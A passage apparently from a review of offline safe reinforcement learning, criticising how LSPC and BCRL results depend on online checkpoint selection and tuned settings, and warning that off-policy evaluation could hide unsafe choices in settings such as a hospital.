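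Researchers also use the simulators to choose settings, which an offline learner cannot do. LSPC's creators tested their policy every 20,000 training steps and reported the best version. LSPC is within the limit on 37 of the 38 tasks when Brahmanage and Kumar follow this procedure over a million steps, but on 20 when they stop after the standard 100,000 or 200,000 steps and use the final policy. Choosing among 50 versions by running them accounts for part of the difference, and longer training may also contribute.

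BCRL's results depend on its settings. On BallRun, where a ball moves along a corridor, its normalised cost is 0.07 with the expectile that Brahmanage and Kumar chose for the cost estimate, but 3.09 and 3.79 with the next two values they tried. Keswani and colleagues use the same settings for every task, but they chose the number of candidate actions after running policies on five of the benchmark's tasks. A hospital would have to make such choices with off-policy evaluation, whose errors could easily hide the difference between a safe setting and one with a cost three times the limit.
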